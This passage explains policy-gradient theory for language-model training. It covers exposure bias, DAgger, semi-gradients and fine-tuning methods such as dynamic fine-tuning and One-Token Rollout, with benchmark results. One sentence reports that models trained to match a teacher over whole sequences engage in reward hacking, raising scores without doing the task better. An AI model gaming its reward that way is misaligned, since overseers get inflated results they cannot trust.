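This $Q$ includes no entropy, unlike the $Q$ in inverse reinforcement learning. In the original example, the expected return is 1 when the first token is A and 3 when it is B. Using these returns as one-token rewards gives a gradient of $0.5 \times (1 - 2) = -0.5$ for A's logit, which equals the whole-sequence gradient.

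Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, prove that this always works. Their *policy gradient theorem* states that

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_s d_\theta(s) \sum_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

In general, $d_\theta(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$. Here each state is a prefix, which gets longer with every token and so cannot recur within a response. Therefore $d_\theta(s)$ is the probability that a response passes through $s$.

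The proof is short for text. The value of a prefix is the average expected return of its tokens, $V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$. The product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta V^{\pi}(s').$$

The second sum contains $\nabla_\theta V^{\pi}(s')$ in place of $\nabla_\theta Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ because the immediate reward does not depend on $\theta$. This sum is the average of the value gradient one token later. Applying the equation to $s'$ and each later prefix until the response ends leaves one copy of the first sum for each prefix, weighted by the probability of reaching that prefix. Starting from the prompt gives the theorem.

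Each of those terms is the gradient of a one-token objective. With the stop-gradient $\text{sg}(\cdot)$, the theorem becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_s \text{sg}\big(d_\theta(s)\big)\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\Big[\text{sg}\big(Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where the remaining gradient acts on the probabilities in the average. A long response thus breaks down into one-token problems without any error, provided that the reward in each problem is the expected return. This reward even meets the condition set by Wu and colleagues, since for a given policy it depends only on the prefix and the token.

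The stop-gradient on $Q^{\pi}$ prevents double counting. The expected return of B as the first token depends on the second-token probabilities, and therefore on $\theta$. But the one-token problem at prefix B already accounts for the gradient through those probabilities. It contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the gradient for A's logit after B, which is the correct total. Without the stop-gradient, the problem at the first position would contribute another 0.25 to that gradient and double the logit's update.

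Sutton and colleagues stress that their formula contains no term for the policy's effect on the distribution of states. It does not need one because it uses the expected return, which already includes the rewards at the prefixes a choice leads to. The split above uses immediate rewards, so it needs a separate term for how a choice changes the prefixes the model visits, and the one-token gradient lacks that term.

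### Estimating the expected return

$Q^{\pi}$ is rarely available, but a program can use the sampled return-to-go $G_t$ instead. A second proof in OpenAI's *Extra Material* shows that the average of $G_t$ for a given prefix and token is $Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)$. Sutton and colleagues note that this substitution gives Williams's episodic REINFORCE. The return-to-go is not a local reward, because it depends on later tokens.

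The drawback is that the gradient estimates are noisy. The next table shows estimates from a single response of the gradient for A's first-token logit in the original example. A response starts with A with probability 0.5, and BA and BB each have probability 0.25.

| Reward used | First token A | Response BA | Response BB | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
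| Return-to-go | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.06 |
| Return-to-go minus baseline of 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.35 |
| Expected return minus baseline of 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Gradient estimates that use the immediate reward vary little but are biased. Using the return-to-go removes the bias but quadruples the spread, and adding a baseline removes most of that increase. Using the expected return with a baseline gives estimates with no noise here, but only because the choice is between two equally likely tokens.

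In a long response, the return-to-go includes the randomness of every later sampled token, so the noise can be much worse. For this reason, Zucchet and Linderman think dropping the future term is sometimes necessary in practice. A separate network that predicts expected returns could reduce the noise, but it introduces its own errors. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoid such networks in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* because they found no general and scalable way to make them reliable.

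### How long the fixed values stay valid

The expected returns and prefix probabilities are those of the model that generated the responses. Both are out of date after one update, so the theorem requires new ones for the next. But training programs often make several updates from the same batch of responses to save computation.

Han and Hu analyse the objective that such programs use, which keeps the old policy's prefixes and advantages fixed and lets only the token probabilities change. At the old policy, the gradient of this objective equals the whole-sequence gradient, as *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also states. Once the policy moves away from the old one, the two gradients generally differ.

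In the A/B example, the predicted change in average return under the fixed values is $-2\,\Delta p + \Delta q$ when the probabilities $p$ and $q$ change by $\Delta p$ and $\Delta q$. The true change is $-2\,\Delta p + \Delta q - 2\,\Delta p\,\Delta q$. If $p$ falls to 0.4 and $q$ rises to 0.6, the predicted gain is 0.30 and the true gain is 0.32. If they move to 0.1 and 0.9, the predicted gain is 1.20 and the true gain is 1.52. The prediction omits the product term because it holds the prefix probabilities fixed, but a better second choice after B raises the average return more when the model reaches B more often.

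Zheng and colleagues find the same kind of error in responses of any length. They consider the common practice of multiplying every token's score by the reward for the whole response. With only one reward, at the end, this is the return-to-go at every step. Suppose that an update multiplies the probability of token $t$ by $1 + \delta_t$. The probability of the response changes by the factor

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t.$$

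The token-level objective corresponds to the sum on the right, which leaves out all products of two or more changes. If 1,000 tokens each become 0.01% more likely, the product is 1.105 and the sum is 1.100. If each becomes 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000 and the sum is 11. In practice, some tokens become more likely and others less, so the changes partly cancel, but small changes per token can still matter in long responses.

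The two policies can differ even without repeated updates, because the programs that generate text and those used for training often compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. In tests with a 30-billion-parameter model, Zheng and colleagues found that training was most stable when each batch was used for only one update and a correction accounted for this numerical difference.

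### Is one-token credit unbiased?

Wu and colleagues claim that treating each token as its own episode makes the reward local, "thereby preserving unbiased credit assignment". An estimate is unbiased if its average equals the quantity it is meant to estimate, so whether the claim is true depends on what that quantity is.

The sampled reward times the score equals, on average, the gradient of the one-token objective at a given prefix, and Zhang confirms this for rewards based on a teacher's probabilities. The same holds for a sum of one-token objectives over the prefixes of an existing text. It does not hold in general for the cumulative reward of text that the model generates itself. In the A/B example, the estimate averages +0.25 when the correct value is −0.5, and drawing more samples only brings the estimate closer to +0.25.

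The claim is also wrong about what makes a reward local. The developer has to choose a local reward, because ending an episode after one token doesn't make the reward local. Even then, the token's credit leaves out the later rewards that it influences.

This has little effect on the method that Wu and colleagues propose, because they apply it in pre-training, where the corpus supplies every prefix and the next token of the text determines which choice gets the main reward. The model's choices don't affect later prefixes, so one-token episodes leave out no future credit. In the mathematics training that follows, the model writes its own solutions, and they use a method that compares the scores of complete answers to the same problem instead of one-token episodes. Their argument would fail if someone used the one-token update on self-generated solutions and expected it to maximise the total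 reward.

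## Where the prefixes come from

In pre-training, every prefix comes from a corpus. In later stages, the model often writes the prefixes itself, and the training program can either include or ignore the effect of $\theta$ on which prefixes appear. The sum of one-token gradients means something different in each of these three cases.

Zucchet and Linderman cover all of them with one formula, in which $p$ stands for the source of the sequences. They write it for a student model that learns to match a teacher's probabilities, but it works equally well with the one-token objective:

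$$J_p(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} J_t(\theta \mid s_t)\Big].$$

If $p$ is a dataset, it does not depend on $\theta$, and the gradient moves inside the average:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta J_t(\theta \mid s_t)\Big].$$

If $p$ is the model, $J_p$ is the whole-sequence objective $J(\theta)$, and its gradient has a second term:

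$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta J_t(\theta \mid s_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \psi_t \sum_{k > t} J_k(\theta \mid s_k)\Big].$$

The second term is the future credit that one-token training drops, which Zucchet and Linderman call the visitation gradient.

A program can also generate sequences with the current model and then treat them as if they came from a dataset. In the formula, this means putting a stop-gradient on the source, $p = \text{sg}(\pi_\theta)$. The update is then only the first term:

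$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta J_t(\theta \mid s_t)\Big].$$

According to Zucchet and Linderman, most distillation papers use this version in practice.

The A/B example shows the differences. Choosing A as the first token earns 1 and leads to no further reward. Choosing B earns 0, but the second token then earns 4 if it is A or 2 if it is B. Suppose the model's probabilities are all 0.5 and 80% of the texts in the dataset begin with B.

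| Source of prefixes | Effect of $\theta$ on prefixes | Update to A's first-token logit | Update to A's logit after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | None | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Model | Included | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Model | Ignored | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model must start with B to earn the reward of 4, and only the update that includes the effect on prefixes makes it more likely to do so.

### What training on given text leaves out

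When the prefixes come from data, the one-token gradients add up to the exact gradient of a single objective. The argument for one text extends to a corpus because an average over fixed texts is a sum with constant weights. For a fixed reward, the objective is the average one-token reward at the corpus's prefixes. For cross-entropy, it is the average log-probability of the corpus's next tokens.

Neither average measures how well the model does on prefixes it writes itself. The implied-reward reading can obscure this, because it describes cross-entropy as an average over tokens drawn from the model. Li, He and colleagues warn that "an on-policy action expectation does not imply on-policy trajectories". The formula averages over the tokens the model might pick, but none of those tokens is added to the next prefix.

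The source of the prefixes matters partly because the network uses shared parameters for all of them. Training has to compromise between prefixes, and it favours those that are common in the data. If the dataset contained every possible prefix and training could adjust the probabilities at each one independently, a prefix's frequency would affect only how quickly the model learned what to do there. In practice, prefixes that contain the model's own mistakes may not occur in the data at all. Zhang uses the established name for this mismatch between training and use, *exposure bias*.

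### The case that errors compound

The best-known analysis of the mismatch comes from *imitation learning*, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded choices. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that small errors can compound, and their bound on the resulting loss in performance grows with the square of the task's length. Next-token prediction imitates whoever wrote the text, so Li, Xu and colleagues apply this analysis to language models in *Generalist Reward Models*.

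Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem. A task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert encounters, the learner's choice differs from the expert's with average probability $\epsilon$. If $C$ denotes the total expected cost, then

$$C(\text{learner}) \le C(\text{expert}) + T^2 \epsilon.$$

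One factor of $T$ comes from the chance of leaving the expert's path, which is at most $T\epsilon$ over the whole task. The other comes from the steps that remain after the learner leaves it, of which there can be up to $T$. Each of these may have the maximum cost of 1, because the theorem assumes nothing about how the learner behaves in unfamiliar situations.

This is a worst case, but some tasks come close to it. Suppose a language has two tokens, and each token should repeat the one before. A model makes the wrong choice with probability 0.001. On correct prefixes, it averages 0.1 mistakes per 100 tokens. When it generates by itself, one slip makes all the following tokens wrong until a second slip reverses the first. The expected number of mistakes is then

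$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1 - (1 - 2\epsilon)^t}{2},$$

where each term is the probability that token $t$ is wrong. The sum is equivalent to a formula that Ross and colleagues quote from an earlier example by Kääriäinen. It gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 tokens. In 1,000 tokens, the model would make 1 mistake on correct prefixes and about 284 on its own.

Mistakes do less damage in some tasks than in others. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of $uT\epsilon$ on the extra cost, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong choice can add if the expert takes over afterwards. For example, $u$ is small for a misspelled word that barely affects the rest of an essay, but it can be large for a wrong digit early in a calculation, which can make everything after it wrong. In this second bound, $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the learner's own prefixes, which teacher forcing does not measure.

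### The reply based on total loss

The quadratic bound starts from a per-token error rate. Cross-entropy also controls the probability of the whole response, because the log of that probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. This gives a bound with no length term.

Suppose each prompt has exactly one correct response, and the model's cross-entropy loss, added up over all the tokens of that response, is $L$. When the model generates by itself, it produces the response with probability $e^{-L}$, which is at least $1 - L$. If returns lie between 0 and $R$, the model's average return falls short of the expert's by at most

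$$R \times L.$$

For example, if the total loss is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 1% of the largest possible return, regardless of the response's length.

The two bounds are consistent. If each step can be penalized by up to 1 and each token has a loss of about $\epsilon$, then $R = T$ and $L \approx T\epsilon$, so their product is again $T^2\epsilon$. The copying task fits this description, so the reply does not rule out its 284 mistakes. The reply's point is that $R$ and $L$ do not have to grow with length. For example, $R$ stays at 1 if a grader gives the finished answer a single score between 0 and 1.

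The total loss can also stay small in long responses, because the model uses the same parameters at every position. Suppose training chooses among a million candidate models, one of which always writes the correct response. That candidate gives every training response a probability of 1, so the model with the lowest loss must do so too. A candidate that fails on new prompts with probability $\delta$ would get all $n$ independent training examples right with probability at most $(1 - \delta)^n$. With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, we can be 99% sure that the chosen model fails on at most about 0.18% of new prompts. This bound does not depend on the length of the responses, provided that longer responses do not require a larger set of candidates.

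Ordinary text has many acceptable continuations, which weakens the guarantee. Even a perfect model then has a positive loss, so the relevant quantity is the excess over that minimum, again added up over the whole response. Call its average $D$. It equals the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the model's distribution over whole responses from the data's, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. By a general result called Pinsker's inequality, the shortfall is at most

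$$R\sqrt{D/2}.$$

For a response of 1,000 tokens, an excess of 0.0001 per token gives $D = 0.1$ and a bound of 22% of $R$. An excess of 0.002 per token gives $D = 2$ and a bound of 100%, which is no guarantee. So low loss on given text carries over to the model's own writing, but for long responses the bound is only useful when the per-token excess is extremely small.

The reply also assumes that the model can match the expert. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, study learners that cannot, such as a robot whose sensors and body differ from a human's. Such a learner must make some mistakes, and it can only discover which ones are serious by acting and seeing the results. A small language model trained on the output of a much larger one may be in the same position, and so may any model trained on text whose author knew something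 missing from the prefix.

Li, Xu and colleagues take the quadratic bound as a reason to follow imitation with reinforcement learning. They prove that training on the reward recovered from the model's own logits reduces the bound's dependence on length from quadratic to linear. Because both results are upper bounds, they do not prove that this training reduces the actual error.

### Training on the model's own prefixes

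A more direct remedy is to train on prefixes that the model generated. Zhang mentions *scheduled sampling*, which mixes the model's own tokens into the training prefixes. Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which runs the current model, records the situations the model reaches, asks the expert for the right choice in each, adds these examples to the dataset, and retrains on the whole dataset.

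Within each round of DAgger, the prefixes are fixed data, so the training gradient is exact. The program never computes how a change in the model will alter the next round's prefixes. Ross and colleagues still prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one of the models has a loss on its own prefixes close to the lowest average loss that any single model could reach on the prefixes from all the rounds. The proof assumes unlimited samples and a strongly convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not generally strongly convex in its parameters.

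DAgger needs an expert who can respond to any prefix, but a corpus contains only the continuations of its own prefixes. Training on the model's own text therefore needs another source of rewards, such as a teacher model or a grader. Zhang points out that a teacher's advice may be less reliable on the student's text, which may contain mistakes and reasoning unfamiliar to the teacher.

### Why the update is not a gradient

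A program that generates new text after every update, but treats each batch as fixed data, follows $g(\theta)$. This is a *semi-gradient*, an update that differentiates only part of what depends on the parameters. It looks like an ordinary gradient when any single batch is held fixed, but over the course of training it may not follow the gradient of any one function.

That was true in the A/B example, where the first logit affected the second logit's update but not the other way round. Nota and Thomas (2019) give a simpler example, with a single nonzero reward, in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*

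In terms of text, their example has two tokens, A and B, and the response ends at once if the first token is B. If it is A, the model picks a second token, which earns 1 if it is A. All other rewards are zero. Let $p$ be the probability of A at the first position and $q$ its probability at the second, with separate logits $u_1$ and $u_2$ for A. The average return is $pq$. The first token never earns an immediate reward, so the semi-gradient is

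$$g_1 = 0, \qquad g_2 = p\,q(1-q),$$

where the factor $p$ in $g_2$ is the probability of reaching the second position. The matrix of derivatives is

$$\begin{pmatrix} \partial g_1/\partial u_1 & \partial g_1/\partial u_2 \\ \partial g_2/\partial u_1 & \partial g_2/\partial u_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ p(1-p)\,q(1-q) & p\,q(1-q)(1-2q) \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $g$ were a gradient, the top-right and bottom-left entries of its Jacobian would be equal, because both would be the mixed second derivative of the same function. The top-right entry is zero and the bottom-left is always positive, so $g$ is not the gradient of any function. The full gradient has $p(1-p)\,q$ as its first entry, which makes both off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$.

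Moving the logits around a closed loop gives the same result. The loop starts at $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, raises $q$ to 0.9, lowers $p$ to 0.1, lowers $q$ to 0.1, and raises $p$ back to 0.9. Adding up $g$ along the path gives 0.9 × 0.8 for the first move, −0.1 × 0.8 for the third and zero for the two changes in $p$, for a total of 0.64. If $g$ were the slope of a hill, the total would be zero, because the climbs and descents would cancel.

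For any task, the derivative of the semi-gradient has two parts:

$$\sum_s d_\theta(s)\, \frac{\partial^2 J_t(\theta \mid s)}{\partial \theta_i\, \partial \theta_j} + \sum_s \frac{\partial d_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta_i}\, \frac{\partial J_t(\theta \mid s)}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ leaves the first part unchanged but can change the second. When the prefixes come from data, their probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so the second part is zero and the update is a true gradient.

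Nota and Thomas study updates that discount later rewards relative to each step but give every step equal weight. They prove that, for every discount factor $\gamma$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1, such an update can fail to be a gradient. With $\gamma = 0$, this is the one-token update on model-written prefixes. In their example, the gap between the off-diagonal entries is $(1-\gamma)\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$, so it is largest in the one-token case. The update is still a gradient when episodes really end after one step.

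It is easy to overlook that the weighting of steps has been left out. Nota and Thomas reviewed the papers behind eight popular reinforcement-learning algorithms whose implementations also omit it, and found that only one paper acknowledged the choice.

### Does it matter in training?

*Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) studies students that learn to match a teacher in the situations the students themselves reach. It proves that these updates do not form a gradient in general, but that the student still converges to the teacher if it can adjust its probabilities in each situation independently and always gives every action some probability. Under those conditions, how often the student visits a situation affects how fast it learns there but not the final result, because matching the teacher is the best outcome in every situation.

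The guarantee no longer holds when training also includes rewards from the task. Czarnecki and colleagues construct an example in which the teacher can distinguish two situations but the student, which uses one parameter for both, cannot. The student's policy then oscillates forever, even when the updates use exact averages instead of samples. The policy converges if training also gives each token a reward equal to the one-token objective at the prefix it leads to, and sums these rewards over the rest of the response. This restores the visitation gradient.

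Even when an update converges, it can reach the wrong policy. In another example by Nota and Thomas, a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of choosing A over B at every step. The first choice earns 1 for A and −1 for B. At the second step, A earns 4 less than B immediately, but that reward and the final one add up to 98 after A and −98 after B. With $\gamma = 0$, the first step contributes $2p(1-p)$ to the update and the second contributes $-4p(1-p)$. The total, $-2p(1-p)$, is negative whenever $0 < p < 1$, so $p$ falls towards 0 and the return falls towards −99, the worst possible. Always choosing A would earn 99.

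Training fails here because the update ignores the final reward. Asymmetry is not the cause, since with only one parameter there are no mixed derivatives to compare, and the update is the slope of $-2p$. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats updates of this kind as biased approximations of the undiscounted gradient. In practice, the size of that bias may matter more than whether the update is the gradient of some other function.

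There are still good reasons to train on the model's own prefixes. Czarnecki and colleagues note that a teacher that nearly always acts the same way in a given situation visits only a small part of the possible situations, so a student trained only on the teacher's path gets no practice in the rest. Including the visitation gradient is also risky because it rewards the model for steering towards prefixes where it will score well. Zucchet and Linderman connect this incentive with reports that models trained only to match a teacher over whole sequences engage in *reward hacking*, raising their score without doing the task better.

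## Training with changed token rewards

When the prefixes come from existing text, one-token training omits no credit for future rewards, even if a developer changes the reward. Cross-entropy corresponds to a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(x \mid s)$ for the text's token $x$ and 0 for every other token. Three methods published between August and December 2025 keep the text's prefixes and change this reward.

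Weighting the cross-entropy loss at one position is equivalent to changing the reward for the correct token. If a program multiplies the loss by a weight $w$ and treats $w$ as a constant when differentiating, the implied reward for the correct token is $w/\pi_\theta(x \mid s)$. Conversely, a reward of $r$ for the correct token and 0 for the rest is equivalent to a weight of $r\,\pi_\theta(x \mid s)$.

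### Dynamic fine-tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues set the weight equal to the model's own probability of the correct token. Their method, *dynamic fine-tuning* (DFT), has the loss

$$L_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \text{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)\big) \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid s_t).$$

The weight cancels the division in the implied reward, so the reward is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token throughout training. This is the fixed reward from the example with A, B and C, where it gave a tenth of the cross-entropy update. By the log-derivative identity, DFT follows the gradient of $\sum_t \pi_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)$, the expected number of tokens in the text that the model would guess correctly. Unlike cross-entropy, DFT is a policy gradient with a fixed reward.

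Wu, Zhou and colleagues removed the reciprocal to make training more stable, but cross-entropy's logit gradients are already bounded, so this change can't explain a benefit by itself. DFT's more direct effect is to make the updates for unlikely tokens very small, so the model learns mostly from tokens it already gives a fairly high probability.

They trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of mathematics problems. The scores below are average percentage accuracies across five mathematics tests, with 16 attempts per problem.

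| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

SFT made some models worse on the harder tests. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 15.9% of the problems in OlympiadBench before training, 12.6% after SFT and 27.1% after DFT.

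DFT also worked on answers the model itself wrote. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 100,000 questions four times each, and Wu, Zhou and colleagues kept the roughly 140,000 correct answers. Training on these answers gave an average of 23.97% with cross-entropy and 35.43% with DFT. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares the scores of several complete answers to the same question, reached 32.00%. The gains were smaller in programming. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 57.8% on a test in eight programming languages before training, 57.6% after SFT and 62.3% after DFT.

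SFT raises the probabilities of the training tokens fairly uniformly, especially those of the least likely ones. DFT raises some and lowers others, so more of them end up near 0 or 1. Those near 0 are mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. This is consistent with the factor $p(1-p)$ in DFT's logit update, which is so small for a token with probability near 0 that updates at other positions can lower its probability further.

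### Where dynamic fine-tuning does worse

If a training text contains something the model doesn't know, the tokens that carry the new information start with low probabilities, and DFT barely trains on them. Wu, Zhou and colleagues saw this effect on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, where SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested this pattern across many tasks. They minimised $-\pi_\theta(x \mid s)$, which gives the same gradient as DFT. They measured how familiar a task was by the average probability that a model gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning. This average was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medical reasoning and 0.01 for puzzles about words drawn in text characters. The new loss clearly beat cross-entropy in mathematics and roughly tied with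 it in medicine. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% after training with cross-entropy and none after training with the new loss. At a probability of 0.01, the new loss gives a token a hundredth of the update that cross-entropy would.

Which loss works better can depend on model size as well as subject matter. When Li, Qiu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same general instruction-following data, cross-entropy did better for the 3-billion-parameter model and the new loss for the 14-billion-parameter one. A developer can estimate which loss suits a dataset before training by measuring the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, but the estimate will be misleading if the model is confidently wrong.

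Two other groups reran DFT itself. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) used mathematics and medical questions in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, and Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) used mathematics and programming in *PriFT*. The table shows some of the average accuracies, in percent.

| Task and model | Source | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 examples | Zhu and colleagues | 12.61 | 16.73 | 27.77 |
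| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 100,000 examples | Wang and colleagues | 20.95 | 23.54 | 35.89 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B, 10,000 examples | Zhu and colleagues | 31.38 | 33.37 | 29.19 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B, 100,000 examples | Zhu and colleagues | 31.38 | 35.71 | 38.06 |
| Programming, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 35,000 examples | Wang and colleagues | 51.83 | 43.86 | 42.19 |

The large gain in mathematics appeared in both reruns. In medicine, DFT did worse than no training with 10,000 examples but better than SFT with 100,000, so the amount of data matters as well as its familiarity. Zhu and colleagues also found that DFT moved the model's probabilities far from those of the original model. When they added a penalty for this drift, the score with 10,000 medical examples rose from 29.19% to 42.03%. Adding a similar penalty to SFT lowered its score to 30.95%.

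Gan and colleagues report much smaller gains in mathematics. Averaged over the six tests in their main table, DFT beat SFT by 2.9 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 3.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.8 for DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct. Much of the difference seems to come from their higher SFT scores. On a standard set of competition problems, their Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 60.7% after SFT and 64.4% after DFT. Wu, Zhou and colleagues reported 43.8% and 64.9% for the same model on a 500-problem version of the test. Test sets and training details vary between the papers, but DFT's advantage depends on how well SFT does in a given setup.

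A controlled experiment with synthetic data in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points to the same trade-off. The gap between performance on training data and new data was smaller for DFT than for SFT, but DFT had a limited ability to fit highly complex data.

Training can also make a model's answers less varied, which average accuracy doesn't show. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 64.1% of the problems in at least one of 16 attempts before training. That share fell to 55.5% after SFT and to 53.9% after DFT, even though DFT made a typical attempt much more accurate. This matters if reinforcement learning follows, because the model can only learn from good answers that it sometimes produces. For Qwen3-8B-Base, DFT led SFT by about 13 points before reinforcement learning, but afterwards the model that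 started from SFT averaged 42.7%, compared with 39.6% for the one that started from DFT. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT was still 3 points ahead after reinforcement learning.

### The reward or the weighting?

Cross-entropy reduces to a one-token policy gradient by a mathematical identity, so test scores cannot confirm or refute this. They can only show whether changing the reward helps and whether a fixed reward of 1 is a good replacement.

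Li, Qiu and colleagues made a cruder change, keeping cross-entropy but skipping every token with a probability below 0.2. The reward for each remaining token is still the reciprocal of its probability, up to 5, which is the kind of reward that DFT removes. This gave an average of 38.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 36.5% for the fixed reward and 22.7% for ordinary cross-entropy. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the figures were 32.0%, 32.8% and 17.0%. In these tests, skipping unlikely tokens was enough to get about the same gain as the fixed reward, and keeping the reciprocal for the other tokens did little harm.

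Wang and colleagues kept DFT's formula but computed the weights from a frozen copy of the original model. If $\pi_0$ denotes that copy, the implied reward for the correct token is

$$\frac{\pi_0(x \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(x \mid s)}.$$

It starts at 1, as in DFT, but falls as the model learns the token. If C's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.8 during training, DFT's weight for C also rises to 0.8, while the frozen weight stays at 0.1. DFT thus increasingly emphasizes tokens the model has already learned. Wang and colleagues observed this feedback directly, with the probabilities of initially likely tokens approaching 1 and those of the least likely tokens approaching 0.

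Freezing the weights raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 35.9% to 39.7%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 53.9% to 68.6%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy hardly changed, but the share solved at least once rose from 57.4% to 63.8%. If DFT succeeded because of its fixed reward of 1, replacing that with a falling reward should have made the results worse.

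These comparisons favour the simpler explanation that DFT works by giving less weight to tokens to which the original model assigns low probability. Li, Qiu and colleagues derive the same loss without reinforcement learning, by considering how much a loss should rely on the model's existing predictions.

One experiment supports treating tokens separately. Wu, Zhou and colleagues tried weighting each training example by the probability of its whole response. These probabilities are so small that a few short or easy examples dominate the training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.75% with this method, slightly below its starting score of 15.92%. They also tried the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which avoids tiny numbers but gives every token in a response the same weight. This scored 17.21%, close to the 18.01% of SFT. Giving each token its own weight scored 31.58%, so the gain depends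 on distinguishing between tokens within a response.

This comparison also shows that one-token and whole-response episodes, which give the same gradient under cross-entropy, give different gradients when the reward is fixed. The model then learns a great deal from separate rewards for the example's tokens but almost nothing from a single reward for reproducing the whole example.

### One-Token Rollout

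*One-Token Rollout*, published in September 2025, also rewards the model for matching the text, but it estimates the update from $K = 256$ tokens drawn at each position. The program draws them from a flattened version of the model's distribution, made by dividing the logits by a *temperature* of 1.3. A draw that matches the text earns a reward $R$ of 1, and any other draw earns −0.1. The program multiplies each reward by the drawn token's log-probability under the original distribution and averages over the draws.

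The loss at position $t$ is the negative of this average:

$$L_t(\theta) = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} R(a_j)\, \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_t).$$

The prefixes still come from the text, because the program never appends a drawn token.

Drawing from one distribution and differentiating another changes the average update. Write $\mu$ for the flattened distribution, $\beta$ for the reward of a wrong token and $x$ for the correct one. The average update to the logit of token $v$ is

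$$(1-\beta)\,\mu(x)\,\big(\mathbb{1}(v = x) - \pi(v)\big) + \beta\,\big(\mu(v) - \pi(v)\big).$$

The first part is the cross-entropy update weighted by $(1-\beta)\,\mu(x)$. When $\beta = 0$, it is DFT with the flattened probability as the weight. Ming and colleagues describe the zero-penalty version as a sampled approximation of DFT, which is exact only at a temperature of 1.

The second part exists only because of the flattening. In the example with A, B and C, flattening changes the probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14. With $\beta = -0.1$, the second part pushes the model away from the flattened distribution, which makes the model's probabilities more uneven.

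| Part of the update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cross-entropy | −0.107 | −0.031 | 0.138 |
| Effect of penalising flattened draws | 0.008 | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| Total | −0.100 | −0.034 | 0.134 |
| Exact one-token gradient for the same rewards | −0.077 | −0.022 | 0.099 |

The method therefore takes a larger step than the exact gradient, in a slightly different direction. Although A is wrong, the penalty helps it a little, because flattening makes the program draw A less often than the model would.

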